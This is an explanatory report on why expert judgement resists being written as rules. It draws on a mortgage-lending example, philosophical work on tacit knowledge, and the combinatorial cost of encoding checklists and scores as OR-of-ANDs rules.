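# Why human judgement is hard to write down as rules, and how people and machines can share decision logic

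## What it means to write a judgement as a rule

Many people who make decisions for a living, such as loan officers and doctors, decide well without being able to say exactly how. Writing such a judgement as a rule means stating the conditions under which a decision follows, precisely enough that a new clerk or a computer could apply them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied why this is hard, and engineers have built systems in which people and machines work from the same written conditions.

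### A lending rule and two applicants

A mortgage lender might use this rule: reject an application if the loan exceeds 90% of the property's value, or if it exceeds 3.5 times the applicant's income. Nair (2023), in *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input*, uses it to illustrate a method that learns a model from people's rules and from data together. In symbols:

reject if (loan ÷ value > 0.90) OR (loan ÷ income > 3.5)

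A *feature* is one recorded property of a case, here the loan, the property's value or the income. All the features in a dataset make up its *feature space*, and a rule applied to that dataset can use only those features. A *conjunction* is a group of conditions joined by AND, all of which must hold. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, give the example of approving a loan if the salary is above 50,000 and the applicant is older than 24. Each half of the earlier lending rule is a conjunction with only one condition, and the halves are joined by OR, so the rule is in *OR-of-ANDs form*, which logicians call disjunctive normal form.

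*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) explains that this form can also be read as a *rule set*, a list of separate rules, any one of which is enough to trigger the decision. Cases that meet none of the rules also need an outcome, which *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) provides through a default rule that has no conditions. For the lender, the default is to let the application go forward.

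Two invented applicants show how this works. Nora earns €100,000 a year and wants to borrow €340,000 to buy a home worth €400,000. Her loan is 85% of the value and 3.4 times her income, so neither conjunction holds and her application goes forward. Declan earned €75,000 last year and wants €300,000 for a home at the same price. His loan is 75% of the value, but it is 4 times his income, and the machine rejects him. His large deposit does not help because, in OR-of-ANDs form, one satisfied conjunction is enough for rejection, and strength on one condition cannot make up for weakness on another.

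A loan officer who reads Declan's file might agree with the rule but add, "unless the income is about to recover." Declan worked reduced hours for part of last year while he cared for a parent, and next month he returns to his full salary of €90,000. The loan is 3.3 times that salary, which is within the limit.

To apply the officer's remark, a machine would first need to know whether the exception cancels only the income condition or also excuses an applicant who wants to borrow 95% of the property's value. If it cancels only the income condition, the second conjunction becomes "loan ÷ income > 3.5 AND the income is not about to recover", and someone has to define recovery by saying what level the income must reach, how soon, and how certain this must be. The machine would also need data about the applicant's future income, but income figures usually describe the past. The Minister for Housing,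 Local Government and Heritage's *Affordable Purchase Dwelling Arrangements Income Assessment Policy* (2025), which governs an Irish scheme for home buyers, uses average gross income over the preceding 12 months. A third applicant might have the same loan, property value and past income as Declan, but his hours might be staying short for good. Any rule that uses only those three features must give the two men the same answer. What the officer knows about Declan's return to work is *unobserved context*, which is information that the decision-maker has about a case but the dataset does not record.

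The lender could substitute a rule that the exception applies only if an employer has confirmed in writing a salary that starts within six months and brings the loan under 3.5 times income. A machine can apply this rule once a clerk has entered the letter. But the rule excludes a self-employed builder whose orders are coming back, and the officer may well have had such people in mind. The officer might also have no settled view on the builder's case.

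"Unless" may also mean that the officer treats the income limit as a strong preference and weighs it against whatever else the file contains. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) models a scheduling expert this way. The model attaches a reward to following each of the expert's rules, so a large enough benefit elsewhere can justify breaking one. On this reading, no list of exceptions would capture the officer's practice, because the limit was never strict.

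### Combining verdicts and combining logic

A lender can combine the opinions of the officer and the machine without writing anything down. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use both. In *deferral*, the machine passes a case to a person, and only one of them produces the final decision. In *judgement integration*, both give a verdict and some procedure merges the two. A hospital might accept a diagnosis only when doctor and machine agree, or accept it when either one makes it. Another procedure is to average two scores.

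Campagner and colleagues' analysis uses only whether the person, the machine and the final decision were each right or wrong, which yields eight possible patterns. This makes it very general, but it leaves out the reasons for a verdict. Somebody still has to sense when to trust the person and when to trust the machine. Citing earlier theorems, Campagner and colleagues note that a fixed procedure based only on each party's overall accuracy generally cannot do better than both parties. The procedure has to respond to the case at hand, and they allow that the features it responds to may have no complete description.

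Declan might do well under either arrangement. If the machine defers to the officer and the officer approves, he gets his mortgage. But the machine's rules don't change, so they also reject the next applicant who is about to return to full pay.

The alternative is to combine *decision logic*, meaning the considerations that lead from the facts of a case to a decision and the way they fit together. Nair contrasts this with merging outcomes. The officer and the machine share one rule set that both can read and change. The officer adds the condition about a confirmed salary, and the machine applies it to every later case. The machine might also propose a better cut-off than 3.5. This report calls this kind of exchange *rule sharing*. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a working version called CoExplain, in which users write or edit the branches of a decision tree and a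 program then adjusts the thresholds or rearranges the tree. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that join people and machines, treats correcting a machine's reasoning as a further step in human involvement, beyond checking its final output or deferral.

Shared logic is attractive partly because people can inspect it. Declan's adviser can find the line that led to his rejection and dispute it. Editors can also foresee the consequences of an edit. Teso and colleagues point out that changing one condition affects many cases at once, and that the effect is clearer than that of changing a numerical weight.

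The law is another reason. In a dispute over an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complicated formula or an algorithm is not enough, according to the legal summary in Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The ruling does not require anyone to decide by rules, but a lender with a short rule set has much less to explain. The EU's AI Act also classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The requirements for that class apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

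A written rule can also cover cases that past data do not contain. In 2022 the Central Bank of Ireland decided to raise the mortgage limit for first-time buyers from 3.5 to 4 times income, as its deputy governor, Madouros (2025), describes in *The Macroprudential Mortgage Measures Ten Years on*. A program trained on earlier applications would have learned the old limit, but a person could have typed in the new one on the day it took effect. Nair notes that test data drawn from the past also lack the new cases, so scores on them are weak evidence of whether the added rule was a good one.

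### Four causes of failure

All of this assumes that the officer can supply the logic. When an officer's written rule repeatedly fails to match their own decisions, there are at least four possible explanations.

| Cause | In the lending example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| No complete rule exists | However the officer defines a recovering income, some later applicant will show that the definition is wrong. | Write rules for the ordinary cases and keep a person for the others |
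| The person does not know the rule | The officer sincerely reports weighing future income, but the officer's past approvals follow the size of the deposit. | Infer the logic from past decisions |
| The person cannot phrase the rule | The officer can pick out the files that show a recovering income but cannot turn the signs into conditions. | Ask for examples, put narrower questions, or accept plain language |
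| The rule uses information the machine lacks | The officer can state the condition exactly, but no field in the data records the employer's letter. | Record the missing fact |

These problems look similar from the outside, and a lender who mistakes one for another will try the wrong fix. The usual response to an incomplete rule is more *elicitation*, meaning any procedure for getting people to state what they know or how they decide. But more interviews will not help if the rule fails because the employer's letter is not in the database. Adding a column for the letter will do little if the officer cannot say how much a letter should count. Fitting a statistical model to the officer's past decisions can show which recorded features mattered, but where a decision depended on an unrecorded letter, the model will give weight to whatever recorded feature was correlated with the letter.

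Some of the causes are easier to test for than others. To test for unobserved context, the lender can show the officer only the fields that the machine sees and ask for the decisions again. If many of them change, the officer was relying on unobserved context. No similar test can show that a complete rule doesn't exist, because we might also fail to find one if the officer knew the rule but couldn't put it into words. The causes can also occur together. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person shows in action but has not stated or cannot state, whatever the reason.

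The research literature often doesn't distinguish between the causes. Nair, for example, writes that turning human judgement into rules is hard, and cites Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, as evidence. That paper is a theoretical economic model that assumes the difficulty. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and hidden attributes of the situation can raise or lower the risky action's payoff. Judgement is the ability to notice those attributes, and the paper defines it as an intervention that nobody can describe. The attributes could be hidden because the data lack them. People could be unable to describe their judgement because they lack the words, or because there is nothing complete to put into words. The model works the same way in each case, so it can't be used to find out which is common.

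Agrawal and colleagues add the qualification that each time a person overrides the machine, the override becomes data. With enough overrides, the machine may learn to predict them. Judgement would then turn into prediction without anyone having stated a rule. They expect this to fail where the relevant events are rare or where privacy keeps the facts out of the data. It could help an officer whose only trouble is phrasing much more than one who relies on a letter that the machine never sees.

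Before they built CoExplain, Chen and colleagues ran a study in which 14 university students wrote rules to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning over a more accurate rule supplied as a guide, but they often asked for help with the numbers. One participant thought age mattered to earning a high salary but did not know where to put the cut-off. A table of typical values would partly fill this gap in knowledge. The students were not experts in any of these subjects, so we can learn little from their difficulty about people who know where the cut-off belongs but cannot say how they know.

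### Rules that are easy to write

Many decisions are easy to write as rules. Nair expects regulations, safety requirements and standard business processes to be fairly straightforward, and gives the example of qSOFA, a bedside check for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sepsis is suspected when a patient has at least two of three signs: a breathing rate of 22 or more a minute, blood pressure of 100 or below, and an altered mental state. "Two of three" becomes three conjunctions, one for each pair of signs. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) expands monitoring rules for industrial equipment in the same way, so that "(A or B) and C" becomes "(A and C) or (B and C)". In the production system, a technician sees the single conjunction that set off the alert.

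Even an exception can be easy to write. Ireland's limit on mortgages relative to income used to cover bridging loans, which let people buy a new home before they have sold the old one. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Targeted Amendment to Mortgage Measures for Principal Home Bridging Loans* (2026) explains that a limit based on income made little sense for these loans, because borrowers repay them from the sale and not from their salaries. The bank therefore added an "unless" to the income limit and kept the limit based on property value. Under *S.I. No. 141 of 2026* (Central Bank of Ireland, 2026), the income limit does not apply if, among other conditions, the loan runs for 18 months or less and no repayment of capital is due until the old home is sold or the term ends. A lender can check both of these conditions in the loan agreement. The officer's remark about Declan has the same grammar,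 but it contains no condition that a lender could check in this way.

The regulation also requires some judgement. The Central Bank of Ireland's *S.I. No. 546/2022* (2022), which contains the main rules, clearly defines income as total gross annual income before tax. It needs several sub-clauses to define a first-time borrower, a category that includes some people whose marriage has ended and who have given up their share of the old home. Other definitions depend on whether a borrower "intends to occupy" the property, or on whether there is a "reasonable prospect" of missed payments. The property's value, one of the two figures in the 90% condition, is often an appraiser's estimate of what a willing buyer would pay. In those cases, the machine receives a number that already depends on a professional's judgement.

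The Irish limits also leave room for cases like Declan's. Each year, up to 15% of the value of a lender's home loans to each class of buyer may exceed the limits, which Madouros says is meant to let lenders consider individual circumstances. Records of Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2024) describe lenders' separate duty to assess each borrower's creditworthiness. A computer can easily check whether a lender has stayed within the 15%, but the regulations contain no rule for choosing which borrowers should be allowed over the limits.

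## Philosophical arguments that judgement cannot be fully put into rules

The Central Bank could try to write the missing rule for choosing exceptions, and a lender could ask its best officer to draft one. Several philosophers have argued that such attempts always leave something out. Some of their arguments are about what happens in a skilled person's mind, and others are about words and rules in general. Few bear directly on whether a complete rule exists.

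### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked a view that he called intellectualism. On this view, people act intelligently because they first consider a statement about what to do and then carry it out. The loan officer, for instance, would consult an inner rule about recovering incomes before approving Declan's loan. Ryle's main argument has this structure:

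1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person has first considered a rule for it, and has done so intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself an act, which people can do well or badly.
3. So the person must already have considered a rule for considering rules, and another rule before that, without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
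5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares this to money, which nobody could borrow if nobody had any. His examples of an intellectual operation included following a recipe or a map, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, and a cook can follow a recipe stupidly.

Ryle also thought that intellectualists could not explain how thinking of a rule leads to acting on it. Something has to connect the thought with the action. If thinking and doing are wholly different, this connection needs one part that thinks and another that acts, and then something else has to connect those two parts.

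Ryle's best-known illustration is a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly. He may not recall the right maxim at the right moment, or may not see that it fits the position. Ryle makes the same point with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but does not see that one follows from the other. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and more statements of the same kind will not help. A newly hired loan clerk could likewise recite "unless the income is about to recover" without noticing that it applies to Declan's file.

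Most replies to the regress deny that people must consider a rule to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces this reply to Carl Ginet (1975), who pointed out that someone leaving a room turns the knob automatically, using the knowledge that this opens the door without putting it into words. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), who revived intellectualism, added that only intentional actions call for knowing how to do something. A driver who brakes at a red light need not deliberately think about the light being red. If that thought can occur without being an intentional act, it requires no earlier rule and the regress stops.

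The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, also defended the idea of stored instructions. He imagined a little man in the head who looks up how to tie a shoe and then ties it. Fodor argued that the explanation lies in the instructions, and that the little man is a temporary stand-in for whatever mental faculties apply them. He admitted that he knew of no correct theory of those faculties. He also saw that the regress could return if the instructions for speaking Latin well were separate from the instructions for speaking Latin, because there would then have to be more instructions for carrying out the first ones well. He concluded that there is only one set, which some speakers carry out better than others.

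These replies defeat the regress as Ryle stated it, but *Knowledge How* describes a newer version that starts from the choice between maxims. Applying the right maxim seems to be something a person does intelligently, even when they don't do it on purpose, so it seems to require its own know-how. Intellectualists answer that an intelligent performance can be evidence of knowledge that did not guide it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. *Against Intellectualism*, a reply to Stanley and Williamson, does not defend Ryle's original regress but holds that a closely related one succeeds.

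Ryle's chess player raises a separate difficulty, because he knows all the maxims and still lacks the skill. The encyclopedia gives a similar case in which a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but still cannot swim. Some intellectualists say that the beginner does not yet know this fact in a practical way, and critics complain that this phrase only renames the skill. Pavese (2015) tries to make the idea more exact by comparing practical knowledge to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations that the system can already perform, so a system that represents a task in this way can do it.

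The comparison also explains why the regress does not stop a computer from applying the lending rule. The computer divides the loan by the income and compares the result with 3.5, and its circuits do this without looking up any further rule. The regress becomes a problem when a condition contains a step that the machine cannot already perform, such as telling whether an income is about to recover.

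Ryle thought that skill can be described, although people sometimes cite him as having shown that it cannot. He wrote that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, as Izaak Walton had done for fishing and Mrs Beeton for cookery. But he denied that good anglers and cooks get their skill from such statements. He thought the statements come afterwards, from watching people who already have the skill, and belong in manuals for beginners.

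An officer who is asked for their rules may not have them in mind as sentences, and may have to work them out from their own practice, as an outsider would. Ryle noted that giving advice takes abilities that acting well does not, including the ability to abstract from cases and put the result into words. He applied this to morals as well, noting that a person who knows how to behave can be a poor adviser and that someone who gives good advice may behave badly.

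### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, was interested in what skilled people can report about themselves. He is famous for the remark that we can know more than we can tell. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives a reason for it, which comes to this:

1. When people use a skill or recognise a face, they rely on many small details while attending to the whole.
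2. Nobody can rely on a detail in this way and give it their full attention at the same time.
3. People can reliably report only what they attend to.
4. So people who are using a skill cannot fully report what they are relying on.

A cyclist can ride well without knowing how they keep their balance, or while holding a mistaken theory about it. Most descriptions of a friend's face would fit millions of strangers. In Polanyi's day, the British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Polanyi also recalls that Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of him walking. Polanyi thinks diagnosis works the same way. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but they have to learn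 at the bedside what the symptoms look like.

Polanyi supports the argument with experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock when those syllables appeared but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them, so they had learned a rule they could not report.

However, the experimenters could have written that rule on a card, because they had chosen the syllables. In a related experiment, some subjects worked out the pattern and began to avoid the shocks deliberately. Polanyi's argument therefore applies to the performer during the performance. It leaves open whether somebody else, or the same person later, could state what the performer relied on. Polanyi accepts this, noting that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill.

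He has two answers. The first is that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered each movement must still find the knack of combining them. The second is more general. Defining a word for a thing in the world eventually depends on pointing at examples, and the learner must discover what the examples have in common, which the teacher was unable to say. This answer does not depend on where anyone's attention was, so it would apply even to an officer with perfect insight into their own decisions.

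The face example is also weaker than it once was, at least as evidence about machines. Phones can now recognise their owners' faces using programs that learned from examples, although nobody has been able to say how people recognise a face. A procedure for recognising faces therefore exists, even if no person could write it as a list of conditions or follow it by hand.

### "Has not" and "cannot"

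Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists learn to build lasers, thought that Polanyi's "cannot" had caused much confusion. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, points out that "tacit" means unspoken in a dictionary, whereas Polanyi used it for what people are unable to say. He lists eight senses of "cannot". A person who says "I cannot tell you" may be keeping a secret. We know how to list every possible game of chess, but nobody can do it because the list would need a memory larger than the universe. Other things cannot be done yet, just as nobody could once translate the Rosetta Stone.

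Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it. No deep obstacle prevents people from stating *relational* tacit knowledge. Someone may be hiding it or wrongly assume that the listener already knows it, or neither party may have noticed that it matters. Collins's example is Bob Harrison, a scientist building a TEA laser, a type of gas laser. Harrison had learned that certain electrical leads had to be "short", but when he made them short by his own standards, the laser did not work. He had to hang heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame to bring their terminals close enough to the electrode. At the time, newcomers could learn what counted as "short" only from experienced builders. Researchers later understood that the inductance of the leads was what mattered, and the accepted limit became 8 inches, which anyone could check with a ruler.

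*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as in balancing on a bicycle. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins argues that people could in principle make both relational and somatic knowledge explicit. The result need not resemble what the expert does. His book gives the example of an old warehouseman who can find any part but could not list where everything is. Numbered racks and a good catalogue would do the same job in a different way.

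Collins makes an exception for *collective* tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society. *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (2010), a blog post about the book, gives the example of riding a bicycle in traffic, which requires understanding unspoken conventions that vary from place to place. Collins's own example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable depends on the baker's society. Collins says that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that some genius might do so tomorrow.

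The blog post makes the less cautious claim that only humans can know the conventions of traffic. Driverless taxis now work in city traffic, so that was wrong if it meant that machines could never act on those conventions. But the engineers did not write out every convention, and their systems learned much of what they needed from recorded driving. The taxis are therefore stronger evidence against Collins's forecast about machines than against the view he drew it from, which was about what people can state.

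The officer's phrase "about to recover" could involve any of these obstacles. Perhaps the officer looks for an employer's letter and nobody has asked about it. The phrase may instead be like the laser leads, and a study of repayment records might turn a vague sense of recovery into a figure. Or the officer may be judging whether a gap in someone's work history is respectable, which depends on changing attitudes to caring for parents. Collins says the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel much the same to the person trying to learn them.

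### Rules and their application

Polanyi's point about definitions resembles an argument that Collins takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher. Rules for action do not contain the rules for applying them. Take the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". To follow it, a person has to know what "too close" means and how this differs between an empty road and a crowd leaving a stadium. The person must also recognise which situation they are in. Further rules could help, but they would contain words that need applying too. Set out in steps:

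1. To apply a rule, a person must know what its words cover in the case at hand.
2. If another rule settles this, the person must know what the words of that rule cover.
3. People can write only finitely many rules.
4. So at some point people apply a rule with no further rule to guide them.

This argument is harder to answer than Ryle's regress because it does not assume that anyone consults anything. But its conclusion is modest. People usually agree on how to apply a rule because they have learned to use its words in the same way, so they do not need a further rule. Two clerks who apply "loan ÷ income > 3.5" to the same figures will get the same answer, and so will a computer.

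The argument matters more for general words. The Irish mortgage rules depend in places on whether a borrower "intends to occupy" the property. That phrase clearly covers a family that has booked the removal van and excludes an investor who has signed up tenants. But suppose a nurse buys a flat just before leaving for a job abroad, and will let it for a year before living in it. The ordinary meaning of the words doesn't settle whether she intends to occupy it.

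A drafter could add "within 12 months of the purchase". If the nurse's contract lasts 11 months, she now qualifies. Then someone buys a derelict house that will take 14 months to rebuild and plans to live there for 30 years. The drafter can add an exception for building work, but must then say how much work counts and what happens if the builders are late. Each addition may well reduce the number of doubtful cases, but its wording also creates new ones.

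Builders in the laser example could test a proposed length, such as 8 inches, by switching on the machine, but no such test will show that "intends to occupy" meant 12 months all along. The drafter has to choose a period, preferably with the rule's purpose in mind. The income limit is somewhere in between, because a lender can check 3.5 against the record of missed payments but still has to decide how many missed payments are too many.

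An officer may hesitate over a case like the nurse's because there is no answer yet to report, rather than because of poor self-knowledge or a lack of words. If an interviewer insists on an answer, the officer will make a new decision, which the interviewer could easily mistake for a description of how the officer has been deciding for years.

### Whether a complete rule exists

Every definition of a recovering income so far has been wrong about at least one applicant. That does not prove that a complete rule is impossible, because the next definition could still succeed, especially if the exceptions are getting rarer.

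There is also a simple argument that judgement can be fully put into rules. Suppose that a fixed set of features contains everything relevant to the decision, that each feature has a limited number of possible values, and that the officer has a settled answer for every combination. Then a complete rule must exist in OR-of-ANDs form, with a separate conjunction for each combination the officer would reject. Three yes-or-no features give only eight combinations. With many features, the list may be too long for anyone to write, like a list of all the games of chess, but that is a practical limit and the rule still exists in principle.

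Anyone who thinks a complete rule is impossible in principle must therefore reject one of those assumptions. The officer may have no settled answer about the self-employed builder until the builder applies, or there may be no fixed set of relevant features. The second possibility is most plausible in ethics, where almost any fact about people's circumstances can affect what somebody ought to do, and nobody seems able to say in advance which facts will matter. It is less plausible for a bank, which can decide to ignore everything outside the form. The bank then has a complete rule for its own decisions, but it treats some applicants in a way its officers think is wrong.

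Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how many such applicants there are. Two lenders might both use the income limit with no exception for recovering incomes, one lending mainly to civil servants on fixed pay scales and the other to builders and seasonal workers. Out of 1,000 applications, the first might meet five like Declan's and the second 200. The rule is equally incomplete for both, as far as any of these philosophers could show. But the first lender could reasonably apply it to everyone and look again at the few who complain, while the second probably needs an officer to read a large share of its files. To find out which position it is in, a lender has to compare the rule's results on a sample of past applications with its officers' decisions and with which borrowers repaid.

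## How long a rule must be, and the cost of writing it in advance

A bank that bases its decisions only on its application form can, in principle, list every combination of answers that leads to rejection. The list can be enormous even when the judgement behind it fits in one sentence. Suppose a doctor treats patients as seriously ill if they show at least 10 of 20 warning signs. Written as an OR of ANDs, that policy requires 184,756 conjunctions.

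### Counting the conjunctions

The two-of-three rule in the qSOFA sepsis check takes three conjunctions. More generally, a rule that looks for at least k of n signs needs one conjunction for each way of choosing k signs from the n. The number of ways is

C(n,k) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)

where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

| Judgement | Conjunctions in OR-of-ANDs form | Numbers in a points score |
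|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 signs | 3 | 3 weights and a cutoff |
| At least 5 of 9 signs | 126 | 9 weights and a cutoff |
| At least 10 of 20 signs | 184,756 | 20 weights and a cutoff |

A person who wrote one conjunction every ten seconds would need almost 13 forty-hour weeks to finish the list for 10 of 20. No cleverer choice of conjunctions can shorten it, even if some of them require signs to be absent:

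1. Take a patient with exactly k signs. At least one conjunction must hold for this patient.
2. That conjunction must require all k of the patient's signs. If it left one out, it would also hold for a patient who lacked that sign but was otherwise identical, and who has too few signs to trigger the rule.
3. A patient with a different set of k signs lacks at least one of the signs that this conjunction requires, and so needs another conjunction.
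4. There are C(n,k) different sets of k signs, so the rule needs at least C(n,k) conjunctions.

The doctor could instead list the combinations of absent signs that show a patient is not seriously ill, and treat everyone else as seriously ill. That list would still need 167,960 conjunctions, one for each way of choosing 11 absent signs from 20.

A doctor who stopped after writing 100 conjunctions would have a rule that failed mostly on borderline patients. If the doctor had picked the 100 at random, the rule would identify about 81% of patients with 15 signs, because each such patient satisfies 3,003 of the conjunctions on the full list. It would identify only about one in 1,850 patients with exactly 10 signs. A real doctor would choose better, since illnesses tend to produce the same signs together, and a few dozen common combinations might cover most of the patients the doctor sees.

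A points score expresses the whole judgement much more briefly. Each sign that is present earns one point, and the doctor acts when the total reaches 10. Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, write this kind of rule as

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ ≥ M

where xⱼ is 1 if sign j is present and 0 if it is absent, λⱼ is 1 if the checklist includes that sign and 0 if it does not, and M is the cutoff. A cutoff of 1 gives a plain OR, and a cutoff equal to the number of signs on the checklist gives a plain AND. To make the rule stricter, the doctor changes the 10 to an 11. Anyone maintaining the list of conjunctions would have to replace every one of them.

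"At least 10 of these 20" is a complete and exact statement of this doctor's judgement. But an interviewer who asks for conjunctions might conclude that the doctor can't put it into words.

Real medical scores also grow when someone expands them. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend several other tools over qSOFA for screening hospital patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*, this is because qSOFA is less sensitive, meaning that it misses more of the patients who have sepsis. One of the preferred tools is a set of four signs called SIRS, and *Comparison of qSOFA and SIRS for predicting adverse outcomes* gives their definitions:

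- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells

The four SIRS signs make six pairs. If each condition can test only one threshold, a patient can meet the temperature sign in two ways and the white-cell sign in three, so the six pairs become 17 conjunctions. *The Central Role of the Inflammatory Response* explains that the original definition of sepsis, from 1992, required a known or suspected infection as well as two SIRS signs. A drafter working in OR-of-ANDs form would have to add the infection condition to all 17 conjunctions.

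Points scores have their own limits. Suppose a lender rejects an application if the loan exceeds 3.5 times income AND no letter confirms a higher salary, OR if the loan exceeds 90% of the property's value AND there is no guarantor. This rule is just two short conjunctions, but no points score can reproduce it. Suppose the four problems carry a, b, c and d points, in that order, and the score rejects any application that reaches a cutoff. The lender rejects an applicant who has only the first two problems or only the last two, so a + b and c + d must each reach the cutoff. The lender accepts an applicant who has only the first and fourth problems or only the second and third, so a + d and b + c must each fall below it. The four values would therefore have to add up to at least twice the cutoff and also to less than twice the cutoff, which is impossible.

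A language in which rules can use the results of other rules handles both kinds of judgement. A patient has at least 10 of the first 20 signs if they have at least 10 of the first 19, or if they have at least 9 of the first 19 and the twentieth. Those two intermediate results are defined similarly, and the whole judgement takes 110 short definitions instead of 184,756 conjunctions.

If an expert fails to produce an accurate checklist, one may not exist. Zhang and colleagues' method can sometimes prove this for a given dataset. Their program searches for the checklist that makes the fewest mistakes and calculates a minimum number of mistakes that any permitted checklist must make. If the best checklist so far makes 100 mistakes and the program reports a gap of 5%, then no permitted checklist makes fewer than 95 on those data. If the best checklist is inaccurate and the gap is small, more interviews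 about which signs to include will not help, and the hospital needs a different form of rule or different data. If the gap is large, an accurate checklist might still exist. On seven clinical prediction tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that checklists matched the best available classifiers on some datasets but not all.

### Ratios and relations

In these checklists, an item made from a number compares one feature with one fixed value, as in "breathing rate of 22 or more". The lender's income limit does not fit this pattern, because the largest acceptable loan depends on the applicant's income. If the data contain the loan and the income but not the ratio between them, a drafter has to approximate the limit in steps:

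- reject if loan > €262,500 AND income ≤ €75,000
- reject if loan > €280,000 AND income ≤ €80,000
- reject if loan > €297,500 AND income ≤ €85,000

Declan, who wants €300,000 on a recorded income of €75,000, matches the first of these rules. Covering incomes from €20,000 to €150,000 in steps of €5,000 takes 26 conjunctions, and some applicants over the limit still get through. For example, an applicant who earns €75,100 can borrow €280,000, although 3.5 times that income is less than €263,000. Smaller steps reduce the error but require more rules.

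The simple solution is to add a column for loan ÷ income, so that one condition is enough. But somebody has to know that this is the ratio that matters. A dataset with 20 numerical features has 190 pairs that might form a useful ratio, and the drafter might need a difference or a sum instead. An experienced officer who asks for the right column has contributed a good deal of expertise before writing any rule.

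Medicine has a similar problem with "altered mental state" in qSOFA. *Diagnostic and prognostic value of interleukin-6, pentraxin 3, and procalcitonin levels* defines it as a score below 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, which a machine can easily check. *Comparison of qSOFA and SIRS* counted only recent changes. It gave no point to a patient whose mental state had long been abnormal because of a neurological disease, although the scientists who proposed the score would have given one. To apply this stricter definition, a machine has to compare the patient's mental state today with their usual one.

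Other judgements depend on how the things in a record relate to each other. Suppose an analyst wants to find news reports of attacks on organisations and writes the rule "mentions an attack AND mentions an organisation", much as a participant in one rule-writing experiment tried to do. "Gunmen attacked the charity's office" satisfies the rule, but so does "The charity condemned the attack on the village", because the rule doesn't test whether the organisation was the target. It would need to require that some organisation was the target of some attack, and conditions that test one feature at a time cannot express that.

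Joint mortgage applications raise the same difficulty. "An applicant has a permanent job AND an applicant earns over €60,000" is true of a couple in which one person has the permanent job and the other earns over €60,000. A lender that wants one person to meet both conditions has to specify that in the rule.

Anyone who reads the news report can see who was attacked, whereas the context in Declan's case was unobserved. Reducing the report to two yes-or-no features leaves out the target of the attack. The analyst could add a feature for the target, but a person or a program would then have to read each report to fill it in.

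### Why people leave rare situations until they arise

Even with a language that allows scores, ratios and relations, the officer would have to decide in advance how to treat every kind of applicant. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) build an economic theory around the cost of doing this. They separate *prediction*, working out what situation a decision-maker is in, from *judgement*, working out what each action is worth in each situation.

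One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. When the bank is unsure whether the payment is fraudulent, it needs to know both how likely fraud is and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs €200. If refusing a genuine customer costs €10, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If the true cost is €50, because an annoyed customer may take their business elsewhere, the bank should refuse only above 20%. A better fraud detector would not help the bank determine which of these costs is right.

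The economist Andrea Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, sees a gap in the usual theory because almost all economists and computer scientists assume that decision-makers already know what their actions are worth. In his example, a university uses AI to predict applicants' grades. It may get accurate predictions and still not know how much admitting students with high grades helps its long-term reputation, which also depends on what its graduates go on to do.

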